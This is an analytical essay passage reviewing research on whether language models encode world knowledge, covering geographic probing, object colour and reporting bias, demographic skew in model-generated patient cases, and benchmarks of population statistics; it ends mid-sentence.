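The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, accepted Gurnee and Tegmark's results but rejected their conclusion, arguing that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". Barenholtz claims more narrowly that accurate probing cannot show whether a model has a map or associations, and does not conclude that language models lack world models.

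Defenders of world models can reply that a map learned from word associations is still a map. A person who had never left home could draw a decent map of Europe from travel books. On this view, Karkada and colleagues explain how the map gets into the model, but researchers still have to show that the model uses it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes three conditions for saying that an internal pattern represents something: the pattern carries information about the thing, the model uses that information, and the pattern can be wrong. Probing can establish only the first. To test the other two, researchers have to change the pattern and see what happens.

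### Changing the internal map

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They gave it prompts that name a city and end with "is located in the country of". Partway through the network, they adjusted the city's activations so that a probe would read either a more accurate location or a less accurate one from them. Making the location less accurate reduced the share of correct countries by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero. Making it more accurate raised the share by only 0.2 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already performing close to its best.

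In a related test, the researchers moved the activations for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires and used a separate classifier to predict the country from the network's last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not enough to change the classifier's prediction.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses this study as an example of an intervention that could show that a model uses a map-like structure. The large drop supports the claim that GPT-Neo uses the information, but pushing activations far from their normal values could damage the model's answers whatever the activations encode. The tiny gain is weak evidence for the condition that the pattern can be wrong. A model that had only sorted cities by country would also respond in much the same way, because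 the question is about countries. A better test would move a city within its own country, say from southern to northern Italy, and ask the model about the city's climate or the nearest large town.

Gurnee and Tegmark come a little closer to this with their own interventions on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They found single neurons whose activity follows location or date. Switching off one of the location neurons did the most harm to predictions of climate types and temperatures, which do not simply follow from a country's name. Holding a date neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

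Other interventions concern the positions of objects described in a prompt. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in 74.3% of cases, shifting Llama 3.2 3B's activations along directions associated with left, right, above and so on changed where the model placed an object. This is evidence that the model uses these directions when it answers, but the experiment did not involve the Earth's geography.

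Finding that a model represents the months in a circle doesn't establish that it uses the circle to calculate. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported, based on interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, that the models use the circle to answer questions such as which month comes four months after another. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at Llama 3.1 8B and found a different method. To work out six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

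Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying activations between prompts. When they copied the relevant part from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they copied in the other direction, the model often gave 14 as the answer to an unrelated sum. They found the circle where the model processes the month's name and again in later layers where the answer forms, but they did not find it where the model does the calculation. A model could likewise contain a real map of the world and not use it for many of its answers about places.

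### Newer models

The largest model that Barenholtz compared with static embeddings is the smallest Llama 2, and Gurnee and Tegmark found that accuracy rises with model size. Nobody has published the same comparison for a current model, so the gap could be much larger now. Outsiders cannot probe the leading commercial models because their developers do not release the activations.

Some companies do sell access to text embeddings, which represent a whole passage by one list of numbers. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used embeddings from OpenAI, Google and other companies. They subtracted the embeddings of late texts from those of early ones to get a direction for time, then ranked other texts along it. The ranking put American State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 in fairly accurate chronological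 order. However, each speech mentions the names and concerns of its year, so word associations could explain the order just as well as a timeline inside the model.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, reversed the task. They gave newer open models coordinates in Los Angeles or London and asked them to describe the location. They then compared each description with the text of an Airbnb listing there. Without further training, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B scored below a baseline that picked another listing's description at random, and Gemma 4 12B scored only slightly above it. The random descriptions were in the style of Airbnb listings, which raises their similarity scores, so the low scores may understate what the models had learned about the two cities.

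Chu and colleagues then trained the models on listings from some districts and tested them on others. Models given coordinates as ordinary text were best at reproducing descriptions from the training districts, while those given a location code designed to assign similar numbers to nearby places did better in districts they had not seen. Within a single city, these models learned which description belongs to which place more easily than they learned what lies between the places.

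## Object colours and disease rates, where text misreports the world

Most people who write about Lyon place it correctly, so a model that does the same could be following either the text or the world. Text and world differ on the colours of objects and on which groups of people have particular diseases. Researchers have measured both the text and the world on these subjects, so they can compare a model with each, and some models match neither. A model that repeats the text's errors has learned the text, while one that matches the world where simple word counts are misleading has combined other information from its training.

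### Murders, breaths and bananas

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme used phrase counts from large collections of text to show that how often text mentions an event is a poor guide to how often it happens. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) recalls one example: the phrase "people murder" is more common than "people breathe". Estimating the frequency of events from these counts would make murder seem more common than breathing. In 2020, Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi repeated the experiments on language models such as BERT and RoBERTa. According to Liu and colleagues, those models overestimated how often rare events and actions happen.

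Object colours are easier to check than how often people breathe, because most people can say what colours bananas come in but nobody records breaths. Shwartz and Choi had also tested colours, but they took the correct answers from phrase counts in Wikipedia, so a model that had learned only how often text mentions each colour would have done well.

For *The World of an Octopus*, Cory Paik and three colleagues instead asked online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven basic colours. They divided each rating by the object's total to get a colour distribution. Every batch of 25 objects included spinach, and they rejected the batch if the worker rated spinach as less than half green. They also threw out ten odd answers, including one that rated stop signs as equally red, yellow and green, probably because the worker was thinking of traffic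 lights.

Paik and colleagues used people's beliefs about colours as the standard, rather than colours measured in photographs, because lighting varies and image collections are not fair samples. For familiar objects, people should at least get the order of the colours right. The proportions are less trustworthy. A worker who rates lemons 5 for yellow and 1 for green has in effect said that one lemon in six is green. Across all the workers' ratings, lemons came out 73% yellow. The main comparisons use rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 like ordinary correlations but depend only on order.

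A clustering program sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour, such as carrots, 208 with several, such as apples, and 115 that can have any colour, such as shirts. For the text, Paik and colleagues counted how often a colour word comes directly before the object's name in Google Books. They then had versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, all released by 2020, complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". The correlations below are averages of two standard rank correlations:

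| Objects | Mentions with a colour word | Text and people | Models and people | Models and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typical colour | 5.6% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Several colours | 9.7% | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Any colour | 20.3% | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Writers seldom name the colour of something like a carrot, and when they do, they often name an atypical one. "Green banana" is more than four times as frequent in Google Books as "yellow banana". If nine bananas in ten were yellow and the tenth green, writers would have to be about 39 times as likely to mention the colour of a green banana as that of a yellow one to produce this ratio. For objects with one typical colour, the most frequently mentioned colour in Google Books is the typical one only 44% of the time.

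The models agreed with the text much more than with people, and they differed from people about as much as the text did, as one would expect if they had mainly learned the text. RoBERTa was a partial exception, because its colour rankings were slightly closer to people's than the text's were in all three groups. But Paik and colleagues tried many wordings for each object and kept the one that agreed best with people, which could explain this small lead.

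They also tested CLIP, which is trained on pictures and their captions. A picture of a banana shows its colour even if the caption doesn't mention it. CLIP cannot complete sentences, so they probed its internal states for colour and did the same with the text-only models. For objects not used to train the probe, the correlation with people's colour judgements was 0.64 for CLIP, 0.55 for RoBERTa and 0.54 for GPT-2.

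### The same test on larger models

Paik and colleagues concluded that text-only training puts an inherent limit on what models can learn about colour. A year later, Liu and colleagues gave the same 521 objects to much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Their prompt began "It is known that most bananas have the color", and they compared the probabilities of the eleven colour words. These are the results when five worked examples came before the question (the sizes of the GPT-3 models are outside estimates):

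| Model | Parameters | Typical colour correct | Correlation with people | Correlation with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 0.35 billion | 20.5% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 28.8% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 42.4% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 63.1% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 43.8% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 58.2% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
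| PaLM | 540 billion | 64.9% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Choosing the colour that Google Books mentions most would score 36.3%. For objects with one typical colour, where reporting bias should do the most harm, the largest GPT-3 model scored 82% and the largest PaLM 81%, compared with 44% for choosing the colour mentioned most. Some of the models' errors came from ambiguous questions. Liu and colleagues examined ten PaLM errors and considered only one, red picnic baskets, a clear mistake.

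As GPT-3 gets larger, its agreement with both the text and people rises at first. Its agreement with the text then levels off, while its agreement with people continues to rise. Where people and the phrase counts differ, the largest models agree with people, so they must have used something other than those counts.

The five examples had a large effect, however. Given the question alone, the largest PaLM was right only 42.6% of the time, and its answers correlated more with the text (0.66) than with people (0.46). Without examples, the largest GPT-3 model was also closer to the text than to people. Five examples can hardly teach a model the colours of hundreds of other objects, so PaLM must already have had information that the bare question did not bring out. A researcher who had tried only the bare question would have concluded that both models mostly repeat the text.

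### Why size might help

Liu and colleagues suggest two ways in which a larger model's answers could depart from the phrase counts. The counts include only colour words directly before a noun, but a text may describe the colour of bananas over a sentence or a paragraph, and larger models are better at remembering such passages. If PaLM relied on such a passage, it would be recalling a statement much like the prompt rather than inferring the colour.

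The other possibility is that larger models make better use of words such as "most". People write "a green banana", but they seldom write "most bananas are green". A model that learns to tell these contexts apart describes the world more accurately because it fits its training text *better*.

To decide between these explanations, a researcher would have to search the training text itself for statements about each object's colour. Google Books is only a stand-in for the text GPT-3 and PaLM were trained on. Testing a current model on the same objects would be less informative than such tests were in 2022, because Paik and colleagues' answers have been public since 2021 and papers about reporting bias now often mention that bananas are yellow.

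Frequency in training text still matters in later, smaller models. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), a study of how models put their own internal states into words, tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 4B. Each increase of one standard deviation in the training frequency gap multiplied the odds of a colour bias by 5.7 to 9.3. But frequency was a weak predictor of individual cases. It separated biased from unbiased answers with a score of 0.58 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5.

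Colour may also be an unusually easy case. Kamath and colleagues studied models that learn from captioned pictures, and looked at four things that captions usually omit: where objects stand relative to each other, how many there are, what happened before or after, and what is absent. They estimate that only 0.1% of the roughly two billion captions in the LAION collection actually describe a spatial relation, while 3.2% contain the word "black". Black shoes and a black horse share a colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. This is harder with "before", because "before a game" and "before an exam" describe scenes that look nothing alike.

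On tests of these four skills, openly available models scored on average 54 percentage points below people. Larger models, more data and captions translated from other languages did not produce the skills. Better instructions to caption writers did help. For the same pictures, some instructions led to captions with two to three times as many counts and spatial relations as others. Scale can help a model find information that appears somewhere in the text, but not information that nearly all writers leave out. This result does not apply directly to text-only models, which are also trained on novels, manuals and travel directions.

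### Counting diseases in the training text

For some models, researchers can count words in the training text. Pythia and Mamba, two families of openly released models, were trained only on The Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appear in The Pile near words for racial and ethnic groups and for genders. They then had the models score sentences in ten wordings, such as one stating that patients with a disease "are usually" from a certain group in America, and ranked the groups by score. For 15 of the diseases, they could compare the rankings by count and by score with disease rates from a national health survey.

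The models' rankings had almost no correlation with the real ones at any model size. They mostly matched the text better, especially on gender, but even that match was often poor. Male words were the most frequent in the text for 59 of the 89 diseases, and larger models generally followed this pattern less closely than smaller ones. The models ranked Hispanic people second to last for nearly every disease, whereas in the text Indigenous people were second to last for 86 diseases.

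Part of the mismatch with the world comes from the comparison itself. The survey gives the share of each group that has a disease, but the sentences are about which group most patients belong to. The two can differ greatly when groups differ in size. White people make up 57.8% of the US population and Native Americans 0.7%. If a disease were twice as common among Native Americans as among White people, White patients would still outnumber Native American patients by more than 40 to 1. A model that scored "patients are usually White" highest would be right but would be marked wrong. The word counts have the same problem, since a text that mentioned every patient exactly once would also mention White patients most.

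This objection mostly doesn't apply to the gender results, because there are about as many women as men. With two groups, the rank correlation for a disease is either 1 or −1, so an average near zero means the models picked the wrong sex about as often as the right one.

The near-identical rankings for different diseases suggest another cause. A sentence's score depends partly on how probable a word such as "Hispanic" is in any sentence, and this could outweigh what the model has learned about a particular disease. Subtracting each group's average score across diseases would remove this constant preference. The word counts are also noisy because they include "white" in phrases such as "white blood cells". Chen and colleagues tried software to distinguish these uses, but it was too slow for so much text.

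### What further training changed

Chen and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5 from before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and preferences. Across all models, methods and languages, the rank correlation with real disease rates never exceeded 0.35, and the median was −0.05.

In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, every alignment method made the model favour women more and Black people less on English sentences. None brought it closer to the survey. Training on example answers, or on pairs of better and worse answers, barely changed the order of racial groups. The order changed more in the official chat version, which Meta also trained with human feedback, and in a version with extra training on medical text. These changes did not follow the disease rates, so they look more like shifts in how readily the model names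 certain groups than new medical knowledge.

The rankings also changed with the language of the sentence, even though the sentence was always about America. The Llama and Mistral models leaned towards women in Chinese and men in French. Qwen1.5 favoured Asian people in Chinese and English, and Black people in Spanish and French. American disease rates don't depend on the language used to describe them, so a model that relied on one set of expectations about those rates should have given similar rankings in every language.

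### The patients GPT-4 invented

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to write short descriptions of patients with each of 18 conditions, including their demographic details. They ran ten prompts 100 times each, which produced 1,000 patients per condition. They then compared the patients' demographics with published estimates for the United States.

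GPT-4 often exaggerated real differences. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common among Black people and among women. In the sarcoidosis cases GPT-4 wrote, 97% of patients were Black and 81% were Black women. For conditions that affect the sexes about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, it wrote mostly about men. It underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients, except in cases of hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where it overrepresented them.

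Telling GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group made little difference. Telling it to avoid bias made it produce too many women and Black patients for every disease. When the prompt came from a medical educator in Canada, the share of White patients rose for most diseases, although Canada is more racially diverse than the United States.

Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, added the text to this comparison. They searched RedPajama, a public collection built to resemble the training text of Meta's first Llama model, for the same 18 diseases. Only 8% of the mentions had a race word within a 100-word window. Among those race words, the shares were far from those of the population:

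| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race words near disease names | 37.7% | 45.7% | 7.9% | 5.6% |
| US population | 57.8% | 12.1% | 18.7% | 5.9% |

Relative to population, words for Black people appear near disease names almost six times as often as words for White people. Real differences in disease rates explain some of this, and "black" often refers to a colour rather than to people. Hansen and colleagues also point to a habit of assuming that a person is White unless told otherwise, which would lead writers to leave out "White", just as they leave out "yellow" when they mention a banana.

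For several diseases, GPT-4 exaggerated the bias in the text. Text about hepatitis B slightly over-represents Asian people, and GPT-4's cases hugely over-represent them. The same holds for Black people and high blood pressure. But simple counts of nearby words cannot explain the result for tuberculosis, where the text mentions Hispanic people too rarely and GPT-4's cases include too many Hispanic patients.

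GPT-4 may have learned the association from a few explicit statements, or indirectly through a link such as poverty. A word count gives a sentence about who is most at risk the same weight as a passing mention, but a model may weight them differently. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training text, so the counts in that text could also differ from those in RedPajama.

### Newer models

Repeats of Zack and colleagues' experiment have not found steady improvement. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o by having each describe 15,000 patients with 15 heart and circulatory conditions. GPT-4 described too many men for 14 of the conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o described too many men for 11 conditions, by an average of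 19 points, and too many women for the other four, by an average of 17.

*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer, on the original 18 conditions. The median excess of Black patients across the conditions was 44 percentage points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 in the published GPT-4 results. Both models did about as badly as GPT-4 on patients' sex.

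Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on ten of the diseases and instructed them to assign race according to the real distributions. All five still departed from those distributions for every disease, with GPT-4.1 departing the least and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports a similar test of three Chinese models against Chinese national data, in which the models also wrote too many men. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, repeated the experiment with OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The table gives results on sex from several of these studies:

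| Condition | Model | Patients written | Real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | GPT-4 | 97% women | 66% women |
| Multiple sclerosis | GPT-4 | 96% women | 76% women |
| Multiple sclerosis | OLMo-7B-Instruct | 94% women | 76% women |
| Sarcoidosis | GPT-4 | 84% women | 64% women |
| Sarcoidosis | OLMo-7B-Instruct | 98% women | 64% women |
| Heart attack | GPT-4o | 93% men | 61% men |
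| Heart failure | GPT-4 | 90% men | about 50% men |
| High blood pressure | GPT-4 | 88% men | about 49% men |
| High blood pressure, China | Ernie | 79% men | 42% men |

### Typical patients and typical errors

GPT-4 may have learned the correct sex ratio for rheumatoid arthritis even though 97% of the patients it produced were women, because each request was for a single patient. A writer who wants a typical patient will choose a woman every time, even if she knows that a third of patients are men. Docking and colleagues raise this possibility, and found that the two reasoning models consistently overstated the share of the majority sex. In the first six rows of the table, the models could have produced these patients even if they had learned the correct rates.

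This explanation fails for the last three rows. Someone who knew that half of heart failure patients are women would have no reason to make 90% of them men, and in China most people with high blood pressure are women. Krieger and colleagues suspect that the cause is medical writing, which has long neglected women with heart disease. If they are right, GPT-4 reproduced the skew in the text instead of the real rates, but they did not check this by counting mentions in the text.

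In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning justified the choice of patients' demographics with remarks such as "more prevalent in", without citing any figures. This reasoning confuses a group's risk of a disease with its share of the patients. Suppose a disease is three times as common among Black Americans as among White Americans. Because the White population is almost five times as large, Black people would still make up only about 38% of the patients from these two groups. A model that correctly noted that the disease was "more prevalent in Black people", and so chose a Black patient every time, would greatly overstate their share. More reasoning of this kind could make the error worse, which fits Docking and colleagues' results, although 20 cases is a small sample.

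Ahsan and colleagues found that OLMo's internal state for the name of a disease includes the patient's sex. When they replaced part of that state with an amplified version of the state for the word "Male", the model made every multiple sclerosis patient a man. In an example they print, the rest of the case changed little. Information about race was more spread out within the network and harder to change. The model uses the link between disease and sex when it writes, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model has learned the right proportion of men and women among patients.

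Models sometimes shrink or reverse real differences between groups instead of exaggerating them. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, the prompt fixed the patient's group and the models supplied the symptoms of depression. Two of the four models shrank the real difference between Black and White Americans, and the other two flattened or reversed it. That study tested how ill models make the members of a given group, whereas Zack and colleagues tested which group models assign to a person with a given illness. Running both tests on one model for the same disease, and asking it directly what percentage of the patients are women, would help to distinguish wrong expectations from a habit of writing typical patients.

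## Income, health and habits of whole populations

Researchers test object colours and disease rates partly because text is misleading about them. Models' errors there are therefore a poor guide to how well they know more ordinary statistics, such as how many people smoke, own a home or have health insurance. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared models with ten large American datasets on such subjects. They concluded that the models "do not seem to internalize real-world statistics naturally". Their study is the strongest evidence so far for that view.

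### Ten sources and two ways of asking

Each task is about how one variable is distributed within groups of people. In the 75 tasks that Plečko and colleagues call low-dimensional, a single characteristic defines the groups, as in marijuana use by age. In the other 94, which they call high-dimensional, the groups combine two to five characteristics, as in diabetes by age, sex and income, and the variable is always a yes-or-no outcome.

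| Source | Subjects | Low-dimensional tasks | High-dimensional tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Consumer Finances | Home ownership, assets, debt, spending on food | 15 | 11 |
| American Community Survey | Employment, pay, education | 12 | 0 |
| National Survey on Drug Use and Health | Alcohol, cigarettes, drugs | 10 | 33 |
| Medical Expenditure Panel Survey | Health insurance, visits to doctors, costs | 10 | 11 |
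| General Social Survey | Political views, party | 10 | 0 |
| Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System | Chronic illness, exercise | 9 | 39 |
| National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey | Weight, diabetes, alcohol | 4 | 0 |
| FBI arrest statistics | Sex and race by type of crime | 2 | 0 |
| Department of Labor | Sex and race by occupation | 2 | 0 |
| Department of Education | Sex by type of degree | 1 | 0 |

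Gwira and colleagues took their diabetes rates from the examination survey, and diabetes by age group is one of the tasks. For low-dimensional tasks, Plečko and colleagues counted the answers in the data. Groups that combine several characteristics can contain very few people, so for those they used a program that predicts each group's rate from the whole dataset.

The researchers prompted the models in two ways. For marijuana use at 16, one prompt was "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", with "yes" and "no" as options A and B. If the model gave A a probability of 0.01 and B a probability of 0.03, its estimate was 0.01 / 0.04, or 25%. They repeated the question with the options in every order and averaged the results, because models tend to assign higher probabilities to certain letters. The other prompt asked for the probability that a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana and offered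 22 options: 0%, twenty bands of five percentage points, and 100%. The model's estimate was the middle of the band to which it gave the highest probability.

A model's answers to questions can understate what it has learned, because it may put nearly all its probability on the more likely answer, just as it may describe only typical patients.

### How the score works

Let P(x) be the share of the population in group x, P(y | x) the share of that group with answer y, and P̃(y | x) the share according to the model. The model's distance from the data is

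D = Σₓ P(x) Σ_y |P(y | x) − P̃(y | x)|

This is twice the total variation distance, averaged over the groups. A model whose figure for "yes" is 10 points too high has a figure for "no" that is 10 points too low, and D counts both errors. The score compares this distance with that of a baseline:

score = 100 × max(1 − D_model / D_baseline, 0)

A model scores 0 if its answers are no closer to the survey data than a simple baseline. One baseline gives every answer the same probability, which means 50% for a yes-or-no question. High-dimensional tasks have a second baseline, which answers 0% for every group if at most half the population has the characteristic, and 100% otherwise. For these tasks, the score uses whichever baseline is closer to the data. Plečko and colleagues say a score of 100 means the model's answers are so close to the data that the difference could be sampling error in the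 survey.

The best average scores among the openly released models were:

| | Low-dimensional | High-dimensional |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 22 | 17 |
| Stated probability | 41 | 33 |

These models included Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4. Two of OpenAI's commercial models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, did better than the open models on 63 of the high-dimensional tasks. Because of cost, these two were only asked to state probabilities.

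Asking for a probability nearly doubled the best averages. Much of the models' apparent ignorance in the first row therefore came from how they were questioned. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns* (2026) reports a similar effect across countries. Models reflected local gender patterns when asked about them, but leaned towards men when writing media in local languages.

Plečko and colleagues expected models to do worse on groups that combine more characteristics, because of a 1982 result by the statistician Charles Stone. In the worst case, halving the error in an estimated relation between an outcome and d characteristics takes 2^(d+2) times as many observations, or 8 times as many for one characteristic and 128 times as many for five. The models' scores showed no clear decline from two characteristics to five. They were lower than on the low-dimensional tasks (33 against 41),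 but those tasks cover other subjects and mostly have a more lenient baseline, so the gap is weak evidence that combining characteristics made the tasks harder.

### What a low score means

If 10%, 20% and 30% of the people in three groups of equal size smoke, always answering 0% is off by 20 points on average and always answering 50% is off by 30. The baseline is 0% because its average error is smaller.

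If the true figures for three groups are 10%, 20% and 30%, a model that answers 20% for every group is off by 10, 0 and 10 points, or 6.7 on average. It scores 100 × (1 − 6.7/20), or 67, although it does not distinguish the groups. A model that answers 20%, 40% and 60% is off by 20 points on average and scores 0, even though it ranks the groups correctly and each answer is exactly twice the true figure.

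The 67 points come entirely from knowing the overall rate. Plečko and colleagues calculated that answering every question with the true rate for the whole population would score 46 on average across the 63 real tasks they gave to the commercial models. If they had set the zero point at this *mean baseline*, all the models would have scored close to 0.

This comparison counts against using a model's figures, because looking up one national rate would work about as well as asking GPT-4.1 about each group. It counts less against the idea that models learn statistics from text, because the overall rate is itself a statistic about the world, and the mean baseline takes it from the same survey that supplies the correct answers. A model can also lose to the mean baseline despite having learned something about how groups differ, like the model that answered 20%, 40% and 60%.

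Real models sometimes make this kind of error. In the national survey used in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, the average depression score was 4.3 for people with low incomes, 3.1 for those with middle incomes and 2.2 for those with high incomes. The averages from the four models were about 9.7, 6.3 and 5.0, which are in the right order but roughly twice as high. The prompts described the low-income people as enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor Americans, and the real average for that narrower group is 5.5. The models' average for women was 0.8 points higher than for men, close to the real difference of 0.9, but both averages were about 4 points too high.

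The choice of baseline also affects which tasks look hardest. GPT-4.1 scored 0 on eleven tasks that Plečko and colleagues later repeated with web access. Eight are about marijuana, two about health insurance and one about cigarettes. About half of Americans have tried marijuana, so always answering 50% comes close for many groups. If the true rates in three equal groups were 45%, 50% and 55%, that answer would be off by 3.3 points on average, so a model that was off by 4 points for every group would score 0. More than nine in ten Americans have health insurance, so always answering 100% is hard to beat.

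GPT-4.1 still scored 0 on all eleven tasks when it had web access. Plečko and colleagues do not explain why. A search would have helped only if it had found figures for each group accurate to within a few points and the model had used them.

Other features of the scoring favour the models. Because negative scores count as 0, a very bad answer on one task does not cancel a lucky one on another, and a model that beats the baseline on just one task has an average above zero. The best model's average of 41 is too high to explain in this way. It means that the model removed a substantial part of the baseline's error, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that language models "do not contain knowledge on observational distributions". The results section makes the more cautious claim that they contain some.

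The newest models in the comparison, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, came out in April 2025, so the scores are not a good guide to current models. The evidence indicates only that, with these two ways of asking, models of early 2025 gave estimates for American subgroups that were better than trivial guesses but often too inaccurate to rely on.

### Published tables and invented lives

The models did best on the FBI, census, Department of Education and Department of Labor data. The FBI and the two departments publish the exact tables that Plečko and colleagues used, so the models may have been trained on the answers. However, an occupation such as nursing is far from half male and half female, so even a rough estimate of the split can easily beat the even-odds baseline.

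Plečko and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing each task's score with the *entropy* of the model's answers, which is low when the model puts almost all its probability on one option. A model that had memorised a question and its answer should have low entropy and a high score. They found no such relation in Llama 3 8B or Phi-4. But this check looks for memorised test questions, and hardly anyone would have published the question about 16-year-olds with its 22 options. A model trained on a table of drug use by age might still split its probability between two neighbouring bands, so the check could miss it.

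Plečko and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to testing whether a model can learn statistics from individual cases. They sampled 2,500 people from the drug survey and 2,500 from the telephone health survey, and had Gemma 3 27B write a short story about each one. One story is about Ethan, a 22-year-old who works part-time in a bookshop, does not smoke or drink, and has never tried marijuana. No story contains a percentage, but a tally of all the stories from one survey would give an estimate of an overall rate to within about two percentage points. They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to predict the text of these stories.

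When the models had to state probabilities on the drug survey's low-dimensional tasks, Llama improved on 6 of 10 and Mistral on 3 of 10. Both scored 0 on all 33 high-dimensional tasks before and after. With question answering, the gains on these tasks were few and small. On the health survey, some scores rose and others fell sharply.

So neither model turned thousands of cases into reliable rates. But the experiment was small. Both models soon began to memorise the stories, as shown by their growing error on held-out ones, and Plečko and colleagues kept the versions from before that point. The prompt they print for the drug-survey stories also lists alcohol use twice, the second time with the person's cigarette use filled in. If they used it in that form, some stories will have misstated who drinks. They also trained the models to continue stories but tested them with multiple-choice questions.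 A more direct test would have been to have the models write new stories about 22-year-olds and count how many of the characters had tried marijuana.

Instruction tuning, which trains models to be helpful and inoffensive, did not generally hide knowledge that the base models could express. In every model family, the instruction-tuned version did as well as the base model or better on average. Most models did slightly worse on the 118 tasks that mention sex or race than on the other 51, but the difference was too small to explain the low scores.

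### From statistics to causes

Plečko and colleagues also draw a conclusion about causal knowledge, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions about what can be observed, such as how many smokers have lung cancer. Doing covers the effects of an action, such as how many people would get lung cancer if everyone stopped smoking. Imagining covers what would have happened if the past had been different, such as whether a particular patient would have stayed healthy without smoking.

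A theorem about this hierarchy states that observed frequencies do not in general determine the answers to questions about doing and imagining without causal assumptions. Plečko and colleagues emphasise that causal assumptions are also not enough without the observed frequencies. They infer that a model's causal conclusions are not guaranteed to be valid if its distribution differs from the true one.

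A common way to estimate an effect shows why the frequencies matter. If z stands for everything that influences both treatment and outcome, then

P(outcome if everyone were treated) = Σ_z P(outcome | treated, z) P(z)

A model with wrong values for the terms on the right can easily get a wrong result.

However, a conclusion can be correct without being guaranteed. Suppose 80% of mild cases and 40% of severe cases recover with a certain drug, and 70% and 30% recover without it. A fifth of patients are severe cases, but a model's estimate is half. It will predict a recovery rate of 60% with the drug and 50% without it, when the true rates are 72% and 62%. Both predictions are wrong, but the model's estimate of the drug's effect, 10 percentage points, is correct.

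The condition is also extremely strict, since no doctor knows the true distribution exactly and no survey measures it exactly. A model also does not have to calculate causal effects from frequencies, because its training text includes reports of experiments that measured those effects. In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, Plečko and colleagues wrote that a negative result "warrants skepticism" about models' causal claims. The results support that wording better than the later abstract's claim that the models' causal knowledge is limited too. Testing that claim would require asking the models causal questions.

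### Accuracy that comes from the average

The mean baseline was just as hard to beat in *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026), which used the World Values Survey, in which people around the world answer the same questions. The data cover happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people, from three rounds of the survey in five countries, including Germany and Mexico. The researchers divided the respondents into up to 687 groups by country, survey round, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and had models answer as a member of each group.

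The overall score is the cube root of the product of three scores, so it is 0 if any of them is 0. *Accuracy* is 1 minus the average distance between the model's answers and the survey's, where confusing "very happy" with "quite happy" counts for less than confusing it with "not at all happy". *Adaptability* compares the typical distance between groups in the model's answers with that in the survey. It is 1 if the distances are equal and 0.5 if the model halves or doubles them. *Structure* is the rank correlation between the distances for each pair of groups in the model's answers and in the survey, so it is high when the groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the model's answers.

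Applied to the three groups of smokers, this method and the one used by Plečko and colleagues disagree completely about which model is best:

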